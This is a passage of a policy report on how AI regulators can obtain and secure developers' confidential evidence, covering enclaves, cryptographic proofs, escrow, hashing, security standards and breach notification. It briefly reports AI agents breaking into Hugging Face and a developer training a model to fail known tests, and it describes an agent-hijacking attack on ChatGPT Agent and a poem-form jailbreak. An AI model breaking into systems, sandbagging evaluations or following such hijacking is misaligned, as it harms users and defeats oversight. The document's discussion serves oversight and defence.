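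Confidential information can still leak or be stolen through embedded evaluators, who leave knowing a good deal and may keep records elsewhere. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes unreleased models that staff discuss only by animal codename, and model outputs that only the researchers on that evaluation can open. METR now works with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so if these protections failed, one breach could expose confidential information from two competitors.

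### Testing a model remotely

When testers use a model remotely, as the British and American institutes do, the developer keeps the weights and the testers keep the answers. Both normally have a copy of the questions afterwards.

Testers can learn a lot this way. OpenAI gave CAISI, the American institute, early access to ChatGPT Agent, a system that uses a computer on a person's behalf, and CAISI later attacked the released version. It found two new vulnerabilities and combined them with a technique for hijacking the AI agent. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the combined attack worked about half the time and could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites.

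CAISI ended up holding a working attack on an OpenAI product. A regulator that tests remotely needs a rule for such discoveries. For example, it could give the details to the developer and delete its own copy once the testers confirm the repair.

Regulators can remotely query a developer's records as well as its models. Anthropic let researchers from Stanford, Oxford and METR study how people use Claude through its own analysis tool, and published the aggregate results (Anthropic's *Enabling independent research*). A regulator could ask how often an output filter failed in May and receive a number instead of the conversations. It would have to trust the developer's software to count correctly.

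The quality of remote access varies. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) write that outside evaluators often get limited access, limited information and little time. They also note that the EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access without defining the term, so a developer could offer very little and still claim to comply.

### Secure enclaves

A secure enclave is a protected part of a computer that encrypts its memory, so that even the company running the machine can't read what is inside. It could let a regulator test a model without seeing the weights and without showing the developer the questions. A test would go roughly like this:

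1. The developer prepares the weights, the regulator prepares the questions, and they agree on the software that will run the test.
2. One of them rents a machine with an enclave and starts the software.
3. The chip produces a signed hash of that software, a short fingerprint that would be different if anyone had changed the program. Both sides check it. This step is called attestation.
4. Each side sends its secret into the enclave over an encrypted connection.
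5. The software runs the test and releases the agreed results. The enclave then shuts down, which destroys its temporary encryption keys.

The developer still has the only copy of the weights, and the regulator has the only copy of the questions.

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes an early pilot in 2024 in which the nonprofit OpenMined worked with the UK's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) and Anthropic. The pilot used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a biology dataset. The process took 28 minutes, but the computation itself took just over one. People spent the rest agreeing on and approving the computation, even though everyone was on the same call.

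In *Attestable Audits* (2025), Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues tested a larger public model, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, in an Amazon enclave. They ran 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. The enclave had no graphics processor (GPU), the chip that normally runs AI models, and ran the model at 1.84 tokens (word fragments) a second, compared with 202 on an ordinary GPU. At the prices they used, the enclave cost about 48 times as much per token as the GPU. Most of the extra cost came from the lack of a GPU, since the enclave itself only about doubled the price. Schnabl and colleagues expect an enclave with a GPU to bring the overhead down to perhaps five times.

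They also had to compress the model to fit it into memory. The compressed version scored 51.4% on a general knowledge test, compared with 58.9% for the GPU version, though the share of toxic answers barely differed. A regulator that audits a compressed model therefore can't assume that the full one behaves identically. However, their design does check that customers get the model the auditor tested, which a one-off test doesn't. The enclave that serves customers compares the model's hash with the audit record and stops if they differ.

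In August 2026 Google announced the first enclave test to protect both a company's model and another organisation's secret questions (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026, *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*). AVERI, a nonprofit that works on AI auditing, tested Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of Google's smaller models, with unused questions from the industry consortium MLCommons. Singapore's AI safety institute tested the same model with its own questions. According to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*, the evaluators could not see the model's weights, and Google could not see the questions or the answers.

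The technical report, *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026), gives neither the model's size nor its scores. Its overhead figure of under 5% comes from the chipmaker NVIDIA, not from a measurement in the pilot. Google could not rewrite all of its software using open-source parts within the project, so the evaluators accepted some code that nobody outside Google could inspect.

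A more basic weakness is that enclaves protect users only if the cloud operator and the chipmaker don't collude. In this pilot, Google both ran the cloud and owned the model, and its service also signed and verified the attestation. AVERI still had far better protection than if it had typed its questions into an ordinary Google account. But a regulator that worries about a developer cheating should run the test on a cloud the developer doesn't operate.

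Model size is the other obstacle. The pilot used one GPU with 80 gigabytes of memory. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, would need at least 13 such GPUs just to hold the weights. Connecting many enclaves is harder than using one, and the timing of messages between GPUs might reveal something about the model. Researchers have also repeatedly found flaws in enclave chips.

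Enclaves are moving into ordinary use. Microsoft sells a service that runs language models in them, according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), and NIST, the US standards agency that houses CAISI, is working with OpenMined on similar evaluations. An enclave works much better for a fixed test that both sides approve in advance than for an investigator who doesn't yet know what to look for.

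### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof lets the regulator check a test score without trusting an enclave's maker. The developer publishes a commitment, a value that ties the developer to one exact set of weights without revealing them. The developer then runs the test and computes a proof that those weights produce the stated score. The regulator checks the proof without rerunning the model or receiving the weights. The proof is a small file that would be of little use to a thief.

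*zkLLMPoT* (2026) describes a design in which the auditor learns that the claim about the committed weights is true but learns nothing else about them. The test questions are part of the public statement, so the developer sees them. Such a proof therefore works for a published test but would reveal the questions of a secret one. It also doesn't show how the model got its score, so a developer that had trained its model to fail 60 known tasks could give a valid proof of the misleading result.

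Schnabl and colleagues describe computing the proofs as orders of magnitude slower than using enclaves. In 2024, Sun, Li and Zhang reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove one run of a 13-billion-parameter model in just under 15 minutes. At that rate, 500 prompts would take about five days, and the strongest models are probably far larger. For now, enclaves are more practical for large models.

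### What the regulator gives up

A regulator without copies depends on a record that the company controls. The company decides how to organise the record and who explains it. If it replaces a model after testers find a failure, they can no longer reproduce that failure. The company could also delete evidence deliberately, or lose it by accident when closing an old storage system.

A judge may not accept an inspector's memory of a document that no longer exists, so a regulator should be able to take a copy once it opens a formal case, even if it normally leaves the document where it is.

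Inspection also takes a lot of staff time. METR has embedded staff at Anthropic. If the EU's AI Office did the same at five developers, with six of its 40 or so safety staff at each, it would have about ten left. Short visits take less staff time but are less thorough. Three outside researchers investigated OpenAI after its AI agents broke into the AI model host Hugging Face in July 2026. They spent six days on site over three visits and had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents with "significantly worse judgment" than people, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). A small agency without a travel budget may have to choose between asking for copies and not checking at all.

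Sealed hashes partly solve the problem of altered evidence. At the end of a visit, the inspector computes a hash of each document and takes the list away. If the company later produces a file with a different hash, the regulator knows it isn't the same file. But the regulator can't recover a deleted file from its hash.

Preservation orders are meant to prevent deletion by requiring the company to keep specified records. Under US federal law, anyone who destroys records to obstruct a federal agency's investigation also faces up to 20 years in prison. But a foreign developer may be hard to prosecute, and the regulator must know that the records exist. An order works better with a hash, which proves that the company once had the file.

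Escrow protects against deletion and loss. A neutral third party holds a sealed copy and releases it only under agreed conditions, such as a court order. Thieves could target this copy too, so the company should encrypt it before depositing it. The company could then split the key into three pieces, any two of which open the file, keep one, and give the others to the regulator and a court. The escrow agent would have the file but no key, and a thief who broke into the regulator would get only one piece, which can't open the file by itself. If the company refused to cooperate, the regulator and the court could still open the file together. Someone must also check that the company deposits the right document. An inspector can do this on site by comparing hashes before the company encrypts it.

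### Leaving information out

Regulators can also decide they don't need some information at all. The Consolidated Audit Trail is a database of orders and trades in US shares and options that helps the SEC and the exchanges trace market manipulation. The original plan included customers' Social Security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. Objections grew after the SEC disclosed the EDGAR breach in 2017.

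In March 2020 the SEC allowed the database's operators to drop those three fields. Brokers would convert each Social Security number into a code, so regulators could still see that one person had placed orders through two brokers. In February 2025 the SEC also exempted most individual customers' names, addresses and birth years from reporting. Brokers still have this information, and investigators can ask for it when a particular trader looks suspicious. Asking takes time and might alert the broker, but a thief can no longer get everyone's details from one database.

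When a regulator needs information only once, deleting it on a fixed date can also limit what a later breach exposes, provided the deletion covers mailboxes and backups. American agencies also need the National Archives to approve their deletion schedules, so they should set the dates before they start collecting information.

### Sorting one model report

Suppose a developer releases a model on 1 March 2027 and the regulator is free to choose what to collect. It could sort the developer's report like this:

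| Part of the report | Treatment | What the regulator keeps | Deletion date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores and a summary of methods | Submit | The full text | 1 March 2032 |
| Argument that the risks are acceptable | Submit | The full text | 1 March 2032 |
| Known safeguard weaknesses | Show on site | A severity rating and repair deadline for each | 1 September 2027 |
| Plans for the next six months | Show on site | A note of any change to the expected risk | 1 September 2027 |
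| Sample answers with dangerous content | Show on site | Reference numbers and the inspector's grades | 1 March 2028 |
| How the developer protects its weights | Show on site | A list of improvements due, without locations or network details | 1 March 2028 |
| Model weights | Never collect | A hash | 1 March 2037 |
| Names of users | Never collect | Nothing | Same day, if they arrive by mistake |

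The developer keeps the originals of everything except the users' names until 1 March 2037, which matches the ten years that the EU's Code requires developers to keep detailed records. The regulator keeps the scores for five years because it will want to compare them with later models' scores, and a thief gains little from them once the developer has published them. It deletes the list of weaknesses after six months, by which time the developer should have repaired them. If a repair is late or an investigation begins, an official can extend a date but must set a new one and record the reason.

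A thief who broke into this regulator in June 2027 might learn that weakness number 7 was serious and that its repair was due on the 15th, but not how to exploit it. But if somebody exploited weakness 7 that same week, officials would have to get the details from the developer before they could warn anyone else, so they would need a contact there who answers at night.

The EU could not adopt this arrangement under its present Code, which puts sample answers and security measures in the Model Report. The EU would have to amend the Code or let developers show those parts on site.

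## How should a regulator protect the evidence it must keep?

A regulator has to keep some evidence on its own systems, including the sample answers and security descriptions in the EU's Model Reports. Many known losses involved ordinary security gaps, such as one account that could open too many mailboxes or an alert that nobody acted on. A regulator can close many of these gaps without specialized technology, although no control blocks every way to steal a file.

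### Receiving the file

A developer filing a 10-megabyte Model Report should upload it through a channel built for submissions, because emailing it immediately puts copies in at least two mailboxes. The OCC's intruder read supervisory information in staff email, while the agency reported no intrusion into its two file exchange systems. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies can protect their technical know-how. It places a ban on sending sensitive material over insecure channels at the second of its five security levels, among measures it describes as cheap for the protection they give.

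Attackers target submission channels, as the EDGAR and chemical security system breaches showed. The upload server should therefore pass each file to an internal store and delete its own copy within minutes. This would limit what a thief could find there on any given day, though it might not stop one as fast as the EDGAR thieves. The channel can't stop an official from downloading a report and emailing it to a colleague, but officials have less reason to attach the file if they can send a link to the stored copy.

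Officials should log in with a hardware security key, a small device that holds a secret and never reveals it. The official touches the key, which signs a one-time message from the website. The signature covers the website's address, so a fake login page can't collect anything that works on the real one. The American research institute RAND (2024) includes these keys in the second of its five security levels for AI model weights. Hardware keys might have helped EMA, where intruders reportedly exploited a weakness in the two-step login, but nobody has said publicly what the weakness was.

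A hardware key does not stop an intruder who gets in without using an official's login, as the EDGAR hackers allegedly did and the OCC's intruder did. It also does not stop malicious software on an official's computer from opening files in the official's name once they have logged in.

### Storing it

A regulator should keep each developer's files in a separate compartment with its own encryption key. Separating IT systems doesn't stop one breach from exposing several companies if a single system holds all their files. EMA said that the 2020 attack was limited to one IT application, but that application still exposed the submissions of at least two competing vaccine makers.

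The regulator should hold its encryption keys in a separate device that decrypts files on request and never releases the keys. CISA found copies of its keys in the same environment as the chemical plants' data. Encryption protects against someone who steals a disk or a backup, but not against an intruder with a valid account.

Each compartment should have a list of the people who can open it, with an end date for each name. At the FDIC, Allison Aytes could open every company's resolution plan unless she declared a conflict of interest. If the AI Office named six readers for each developer, a dishonest reader could still take one developer's report, but not the other four. Somebody also needs to remove people from the list when they change jobs or apply to work for a developer, though they may not mention that they have applied.

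Administrators are harder to limit because they maintain the system that enforces the limits. One remedy is dual authorisation, in which two people must approve a sensitive action. *Enhanced Security Requirements for Protecting Controlled Unclassified Information* (Ross and Pillitteri, 2025), a draft from the US standards agency NIST, lists it among the protections against the most persistent attackers. At a regulator, an administrator would need approval from someone on the policy side to add a reader to a compartment. The administrator's extra powers would also expire after perhaps two hours.

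The same limit should apply to software accounts. Backup software can copy encrypted files without reading them, so it doesn't need the keys. A search tool has to read the files, so each compartment should have its own search tool. Then an intruder who took over one service account would get either unreadable files or one developer's files. Dual authorisation fails if the second person approves everything out of habit, or if an intruder finds a flaw in the approval software.

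### Noticing a theft

The system should record every time someone opens, prints or downloads a file, and immediately send the record to a separate log that the system's administrators can't edit. CISA lacked good enough records to tell the chemical plants whether anyone had read their plans. Someone outside the IT department should review the records. The SEC's IT managers decided in 2016 that an intrusion into their system was not serious, and support staff for the Reserve Bank of New Zealand's file-transfer product didn't respond to its alerts. In a simple review, the lead official on each case would get a weekly list of who opened the files and say whether each person had a reason.

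Logs don't prevent a theft. They mainly help a regulator to discover it and to tell the right developer.

Alerts on bulk copying can be faster, but the FDIC's monitoring tool flagged Aytes's copying only 13 days after she had left. The system should stop a large download until a second person approves it. A patient thief can still stay under a fixed limit. If the limit is 50 files a day, an intruder who takes five each working day for 20 months, roughly the time the OCC's intruder reportedly had, ends up with about 2,100. A limit based on what each official normally opens would be harder to evade but would interrupt more legitimate work when officials start a new case.

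Decoys can catch some thieves who work slowly. The regulator could create a compartment for a developer that doesn't exist and set an alarm for any attempt to open it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also list "canary traps", in which an organisation plants false information to find out who is leaking. Regulators should be wary of those, since a reviewer might rely on the false information. Invisible marks that differ between readers' copies could help trace a leak without changing the evidence.

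A regulator should also ask each supplier which of its staff can see the regulator's files, how it warns customers about flaws, and whom to phone if a warning doesn't arrive. New Zealand's Reserve Bank might have installed Accellion's fix sooner if the two had agreed on a second way of sending urgent notices. These checks would not have revealed the MOVEit flaw that let criminals take Ofcom's files, because hardly anyone knew about it.

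The regulator can keep the most damaging pages on a computer with no network connection, in a locked room. For a Model Report, those would include any network diagrams and the safeguard weaknesses the developer has not yet fixed. Attackers can't reach pages stored there through flaws like those in CISA's remote-access device. An official in the room can still memorise a page or photograph the screen with a hidden phone. RAND also lists break-ins to disconnected networks among the attacks developers should expect. A typical example is an infected memory stick brought in with a software update.

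### Standards a regulator could meet

American federal agencies have to follow NIST security standards. *Control Baselines for Information Systems and Organizations* (NIST, 2020) gives low, moderate and high sets of controls for federal systems. According to cyber.trackr.live's *Baseline coverage heat map*, an unofficial tally, the low set contains 149 controls and enhancements, the moderate set 287 and the high set 370. An agency chooses between them mainly by how much harm a system failure would do. The baselines are therefore not tied to a particular kind of attacker, so a developer told that its files are on a "high" system can't tell from that whether the system could keep out a foreign intelligence service.

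Pillitteri and Ross (2026) published the final version of NIST's enhanced requirements, SP 800-172, in May 2026. It addresses "advanced persistent threats", groups with the skill and money to keep trying by several routes while they adapt to the defences. The September 2025 draft assumes that such a group may get in despite the best safeguards, so it combines measures to keep intruders out with others that limit the damage and help the organisation keep working.

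NIST wrote SP 800-172 for organisations outside the government that hold sensitive federal information, not for federal agencies. An American regulator could write the requirements into its contract with a university laboratory that reviews part of a submission. A company that keeps files or runs a system on the regulator's behalf must instead meet the federal security law that binds the regulator. Agencies don't have to demand every requirement, so a claim to use SP 800-172 could cover many of them or only a few. NIST derived the requirements from its general catalogue of federal controls, so a regulator could add the same protections to its own systems.

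RAND sorts attackers into five classes by the people, time and money behind a single operation, and defines a security level for each class. The last column gives examples from Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, who adapted the levels to know-how.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Resources for one operation | Examples of measures for know-how |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Intrusion detection |
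| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | One person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Sharing only with teams that need the material, exit procedures for leavers |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Ten people, several months, up to $1 million | Formal compartments, no removable media, data loss prevention |
| 4 | Most operations by leading state hackers | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million | A cryptographic barrier between compartments, two-person access, no wireless internet |
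| 5 | The top priorities of the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion | Isolated networks, government-style vetting, no remote work |

Insiders have far less money than a criminal syndicate, but they are in the third class because they already have access. RAND claims only that level 5 "could plausibly" stop most of the operations it is meant to stop, and in 2024 it said that no one could yet reach that level. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn level 5 into a standard, but it is for AI data centres, not for offices where reviewers work.

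RAND's scale also allows a rough comparison of the other standards. For level 3, RAND recommends that developers follow SP 800-171, the basic NIST requirements that SP 800-172 supplements. Its several dozen measures for level 4 include FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest standard for ordinary cloud services, which builds on NIST's high baseline. A regulator that met only the high baseline would therefore probably fall well short of what RAND thinks is necessary against state hackers.

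Brass-Gershovich and colleagues reproduce RAND's 2024 definitions of the attacker classes unchanged. AI agents have since made intrusions cheaper, so a team with $10,000 can probably do more now than it could in 2024. A regulator should therefore prepare for attackers somewhat more capable than the class it most expects to face.

### Do security levels for weights suit documents?

RAND's security levels for model weights rely partly on the size of the files. At level 4, hardware limits how quickly data can leave the server. Suppose the limit is one gigabyte a day. Copying out two terabytes of weights would take about five and a half years, which leaves plenty of time to notice. Copying out the 10-megabyte Model Report at the same rate would take less than 15 minutes.

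Most work with a model doesn't require anyone to see the weights, so a developer can keep them on a few servers and let staff send the model questions through a narrow interface. But a reviewer has to read the Model Report, and can then photograph the screen, describe the report to someone else, or remember details such as the developer's backup servers having no guard at night.

A regulator should look first at the know-how levels, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues designed for information that people can carry in their heads. They consider dividing information into compartments the central protection. The experts they consulted worried most about human intelligence, including bribery, planted employees and careless conversation. The experts also thought that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, misconfigured systems and former employees. Regulators' record fits this fairly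 well, since several of the known losses required little technical skill.

The know-how levels aren't a perfect match either. Compartments hinder AI researchers, who often need to combine ideas from different projects, but a regulator's files already come sorted by company. A regulator could therefore adopt some level 4 measures, such as a separate key for each compartment, more easily than a laboratory could.

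The AI Office might sensibly aim for RAND's level 3 for all Model Reports, with selected level 4 measures for developers' accounts of how they protect their weights. The EU's Code describes a team of attackers almost identical to RAND's third class, so a regulator that stopped at level 2 could be an easier target than the developers. For level 4, RAND also wants developers to treat the details of their weight security as sensitive, which would make little sense if the regulator kept a copy in an ordinary government file store.

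### Detecting altered files

Even a well-protected file may leak, and the regulator may then need to show whether a circulating copy is genuine, which hashes can help it do. Suppose a developer uploads two files on 1 March 2027. The developer and the regulator each compute the files' hashes and check that their results match. The regulator puts the hashes on a dated list and signs it electronically. It then sends a hash of the signed list to a third party, such as a national archive, which records when the hash arrived but never sees the files or their names.

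In October, someone posts both files online, along with a screenshot of a page. The hashes here are invented, and real ones are much longer.

| Item | Hash on 1 March | Hash of the leaked copy | What the regulator learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test scores | 7c1e | 7c1e | The copy is identical |
| Safeguard weaknesses | 41b9 | d206 | Something has changed |
| Screenshot of one page | None | 93fa | Nothing yet |

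The regulator opens its original list of weaknesses and finds that an output filter failed in 4% of attempts, not the 40% given in the leaked version. Without the archive's record, a sceptic could claim that the regulator had changed its file after the leak and signed a new list. The developer's copy of the hashes provides a further check.

A document's hash can change even when its meaning doesn't, for example when someone saves the file again or removes a blank page. The regulator could see which pages had changed by hashing the text of each page separately. It could also publish a single page, which anyone could check against the signed list of hashes without seeing the rest of the document.

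Short texts need an extra precaution. If a page contains only the sentence "The filter failed in 4% of attempts", an outsider with the list of hashes could hash the same sentence with every whole number from 0 to 100 and see which hash matches. The regulator can prevent this by adding a long random string to each page before hashing it, and releasing the string only with the page.

Hashes also protect the regulator's own review. If a faulty transfer or an intruder changes a figure in the stored file, the next routine check will reveal it. But the check won't detect a figure that was already false when the developer submitted it. Confirming to buyers that a leaked security plan is genuine would help the thief sell it, so the regulator should sometimes tell only the developer and the police whether a leaked file is authentic.

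### What hashes would have shown about the EMA leak

If EMA had kept a signed list of page hashes, it could have quickly identified some of the roughly 900 leaked pages as changed or unchanged. It could also have shown which leaked documents were incomplete, as EMA said some were. This might have prevented the ten days of confusion in which the word "manipulated" suggested forgery.

The screenshots would have been harder to check because an image of an email has a different hash from the email itself. Somebody would have had to extract the text and compare it with EMA's records, which would have revealed the titles that the perpetrators added.

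The emails were authentic, so each would have passed the check, and a series of successful matches might even have made readers trust the misleading selection more. If EMA had also signed each email's date and conversation, it could have proved that two emails shown side by side came from different conversations, without releasing any others. But no hash can show that EMA's reviewers later resolved the doubt expressed in an email of 23 November. To show that, the agency has to explain what happened next and release enough of the record for people to believe the explanation.

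### Staff time and lost usefulness

There seem to be no good public figures for what these controls would cost a regulator of AI developers. Staff would probably be the largest expense. Keeping one person on duty to watch alerts 168 hours a week takes five or six people, allowing for holidays and sick leave. The AI Office has few safety staff, so it would do better to share a monitoring team with other EU bodies. That team could see who opens the files without being able to read them.

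Compartments can also make reviewers less effective. Suppose one developer reports that asking for instructions in the form of a poem gets past its model's safeguards. The same trick may work on a rival's model, but an official who can read only the rival's file won't know to check. A search engine covering every file would solve this problem but defeat the purpose of the compartments, because a search index usually contains most of the text it searches. An AI assistant with access to all the files would have the same drawback, and Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that such tools can show people material from compartments they have no permission to open.

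A small team could read the evidence in every compartment and send the other reviewers short warnings that omit the developer's name and the details of the attack. Its members would be very attractive targets, so the regulator would have to limit their number and watch their accounts closely. The experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should have access to a model's weights. Some thought a developer couldn't secure the weights without cutting that number to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical.

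Controls that are too inconvenient can make security worse. An official who has to book a locked room to check one number will sooner or later write the number in an email. For a 320-page submission, it is probably better to apply strict controls to the 20 most sensitive pages and moderate ones to the rest than to make the whole submission nearly unusable. The regulator can also collect less, so that it has less to protect.

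### Who should audit the regulator?

A regulator shouldn't be the only judge of its own security. The OCC called its security programme comprehensive while an intruder was reportedly reading its email. Inspectors general already audit US agencies from the inside with some independence. The European Court of Auditors has audited cybersecurity at EU bodies, but it published that audit before the AI Office existed. Neither arrangement guarantees regular testing of the system that stores developers' evidence.

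The auditor should attack the system as well as read its policies. The FDIC followed its auditors' recommendations, but nobody tested the USB block that failed to stop Aytes. The auditor could place a dummy report in one compartment and pay a skilled team to try to steal it. The team should make one attempt from outside, one with an ordinary official's account and one with an administrator's. The auditor would then report how far each attempt got and how long the regulator took to notice.

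In a study of security rules in the nuclear, chemical and health care industries, RAND says such rules depend on four things: capable leadership and institutions, clear requirements, checks on compliance, and enforcement. Enforcement is the hard one to apply to a regulator, because a fine would mostly move money between public accounts. An auditor could instead have the power to stop a regulator with a serious security fault from taking in new descriptions of how developers secure their model weights until it had fixed the fault. In the meantime, officials would read those documents at the developers' offices. This would protect the documents without letting developers use an audit as an excuse to withhold evidence.

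Developers have a fair claim to know how well the regulator protects their secrets, as a bank does with any supplier that holds its data. After the OCC breach, the agency gave banks independent attestations for some of its systems. But a full audit report would show attackers how to break in, and any recipient could leak it. If the recipients included both American and Chinese companies, either group might also object to the other receiving a list of the regulator's weaknesses.

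The regulator could give every submitter a short statement of who did the audit, what they tested, what kind of attacker they imitated, and how many serious faults were still unfixed after the deadline. A developer's security chief could ask to discuss faults affecting that developer's own compartment, under the auditor's supervision and without taking a copy. For faults in shared parts of the system, the auditor could confirm the repair before describing the problem to anyone outside the regulator. Submitters might want more detail than this, but they could see whether as many serious faults were still unfixed a year later.

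## After a breach, who must be told and who bears the loss?

American and EU law both require a breached regulator to warn other government bodies quickly. Neither has a general rule requiring the regulator to warn the company whose confidential submission the intruder took. That company will probably bear most of the loss.

### Major incidents under US law

The main law on security at American federal agencies is the Federal Information Security Modernization Act (FISMA). Under the U.S. Code's *Federal agency responsibilities*, an agency must notify several committees of Congress within seven days of having "a reasonable basis to conclude" that a major incident has occurred. It must also consult the government's incident centre and, as appropriate, law enforcement, its inspector general and its own lawyers, but the list doesn't mention companies.

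The White House budget office defines what counts as a major incident. Its *Fiscal Year 2025 Guidance on Federal Information Security and Privacy Management Requirements* (Young, 2025) includes any incident likely to do demonstrable harm to national security, foreign relations, the economy, public confidence, civil liberties, or public health and safety. An agency must tell CISA and the budget office within one hour of deciding that an incident is major. As of July 2026, the White House list of memoranda showed no newer annual guidance.

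These deadlines start when an agency reaches a judgement about the incident, not when it discovers it. The OCC took 54 days to conclude that its email breach was major, so it could report to Congress in April 2025 without obviously missing the seven-day deadline.

Agencies must treat unauthorised access to the personal information of 100,000 or more people as a major incident, and the chemical security system held vetting records on five times that many. A thief who took five AI developers' accounts of how they protect their model weights might get the names of only a few dozen staff, so officials would have to judge the likely harm to national security instead. They would probably call the incident major, but they could take weeks to decide.

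### Shorter deadlines for EU bodies

EU bodies such as EMA and the Commission have less time under Regulation 2023/2841 (Council of the European Union, 2023). They must send CERT-EU an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident, a fuller notification within 72 hours of becoming aware, and a final report a month after that notification.

An incident is significant if it could severely disrupt the body's work, cost it money, or do considerable damage to other people or organisations. The theft of a developer's secrets would therefore probably qualify even if the Commission kept working normally. But the reports go to CERT-EU and to authorities in the member state, not to the developer.

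As a partial exception, an EU body must tell the users of an affected system, without undue delay, what they can do to protect themselves. A developer that uploads its Model Report through EU SEND is arguably a user of that platform. If a thief takes the report from an official's mailbox, the duty may not apply, because the developer isn't a user of the mailbox. Even a user is entitled only to advice on protective measures and, where appropriate, information about the threat. The regulation doesn't require the body to list the stolen files.

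CERT-EU can't easily tell the developer instead. It may normally share details of an incident with outside partners only to help analyse it, with the breached body's consent and under a non-disclosure arrangement.

### Exposed people have firmer rights than exposed companies

The 2014 law behind the American rules, U.S. Congress' *113th Congress Public Law 283*, requires government policy to provide for notifying affected individuals "without unreasonable delay". The Attorney General, the head of an intelligence agency or the Secretary of Homeland Security may delay the notice if it would disrupt an investigation, endanger national security or hamper repairs. The breached agency must also give Congress, within 30 days, any reason for delay and an estimate of "whether and when" it will notify people, so notice isn't automatic.

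The EU's data protection rules for its own institutions work similarly. A breached body has 72 hours to notify the European Data Protection Supervisor, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, the body must also tell those people, with exceptions such as when strong encryption had made the data unreadable.

| Who hears about the breach | US federal agency | EU body |
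|---|---|---|
| Government cybersecurity body | Within an hour of deciding that the incident is major | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware |
| Legislature | Within seven days of a reasonable basis to conclude that it is major | No deadline in the regulation |
| People whose data the intruder reached | Without unreasonable delay, with exceptions | Without undue delay if the risk is high, with exceptions |
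| Company whose secrets the intruder reached | No general duty | Advice on protective measures, if the company uses the affected system |

To delay notifying individuals of a breach, a senior official at a US agency needs a reason listed in the law. Agencies have no general duty to notify companies, so they don't need such a reason to delay telling them.

Other laws do little to fill this gap. The EU's AI Act requires adequate security for developers' submissions but doesn't specify whom to tell if that security fails. California's breach law for state agencies protects residents' personal information, and SB 53 does not appear to add a duty to warn developers. A developer that submits evidence voluntarily can ask for a notification clause in its agreement with the testing institute, but one that is required to file has less bargaining power.

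Regulators usually tell the affected companies eventually. EMA told BioNTech within days, and CISA wrote to the chemical plants after several months. The OCC wrote to the banks on 14 April 2025, almost a week after it reported the breach to Congress. According to Sagalow, many of the banks had already learned of it from the press coverage that the report set off. The OCC had a legal deadline for telling Congress but apparently none for telling the banks, which may explain why it told Congress first.

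Two bills in the U.S. Congress addressed sharing information with companies after an incident, but neither became law. The first had a section titled "Agency requirements to notify private sector entities impacted by incidents". The later bill, in a version from the House Oversight Committee (2024), would have cut the deadline for telling Congress to 72 hours and required CISA to coordinate any necessary sharing of information with companies after a major incident. Any future duty to notify should also cover information that companies volunteer, such as what AI developers give CAISI.

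### When a listed company must disclose its regulator's breach

A company may have to tell its investors about a breach at a regulator. Sagalow notes that banks might have to make disclosures to the SEC, depending on how serious the OCC breach was. That requirement would most likely come from a 2023 SEC rule, which gives a listed company four business days to report a cybersecurity incident after deciding that it is material, meaning important to a reasonable investor.

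The rule covers systems a company uses as well as those it owns, so a regulator's filing portal probably counts. An official's mailbox is harder to fit into the rule, because the company only sends messages to it.

Even if the rule doesn't apply, a company may not mislead investors. A listed AI developer might mislead them by warning in its annual report that hackers "could" obtain its secrets when it knows that thieves have already taken them from a regulator. In 2021 the publisher Pearson agreed to pay $1 million to settle SEC charges that it had, among other things, described a past breach as a hypothetical risk.

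The company can't judge whether a breach is material until the regulator says what the intruder reached. If it discloses too early, it may alarm investors about a file that nobody opened. The SEC's rule lets companies leave out technical details that would hamper repairs, and the Attorney General can delay disclosure that would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety.

### Suing the United States

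An official who discloses a company's secrets can go to prison under the Trade Secrets Act, but the Supreme Court ruled in *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979) that the company can't use the Act to sue. Chrysler had tried to stop a defence agency from releasing reports about the company's employment of women and minorities. The Court did allow companies to use general administrative law to challenge an agency's decision to release information. Such a challenge can block a planned release, but it doesn't provide damages, and it is little help after a theft, when no official has decided to release anything.

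The Federal Tort Claims Act allows claims for negligence by federal employees, roughly where state law would make a private employer liable. It excludes decisions involving policy judgement, which could include how an agency divides its security budget. It also generally excludes negligence by contractors. A contractor managed the OCC's email system, so a bank suing over the breach of that system might face both exclusions.

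A claim is stronger if officials broke a rule that gave them no choice. In 2005 a federal appeals court let the drug company Jerome Stevens pursue a claim that the FDA had posted the company's trade secrets on the agency's website. The court reasoned that FDA staff had no discretion to disclose trade secrets, but it did not decide whether the government owed the company anything. After a hack, a company would need to find a similarly firm rule, perhaps an order to fix a particular flaw by a set date. It would also have to prove that the agency's failure to follow the rule let the hacker in, and that state law recognised a duty to protect the stolen file.

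The US Privacy Act also lets individuals, but not companies, claim for actual losses if an agency intentionally or wilfully failed to protect their records. After hackers stole records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, the government and a contractor agreed in 2022 to a $63 million settlement.

### Could a theft be a taking?

The US Constitution requires the government to pay for private property it takes for public use. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the chemical company Monsanto argued that this requirement covered the pesticide test data it had submitted to the Environmental Protection Agency. The agency wanted to disclose some of the data and use it in judging competitors' products.

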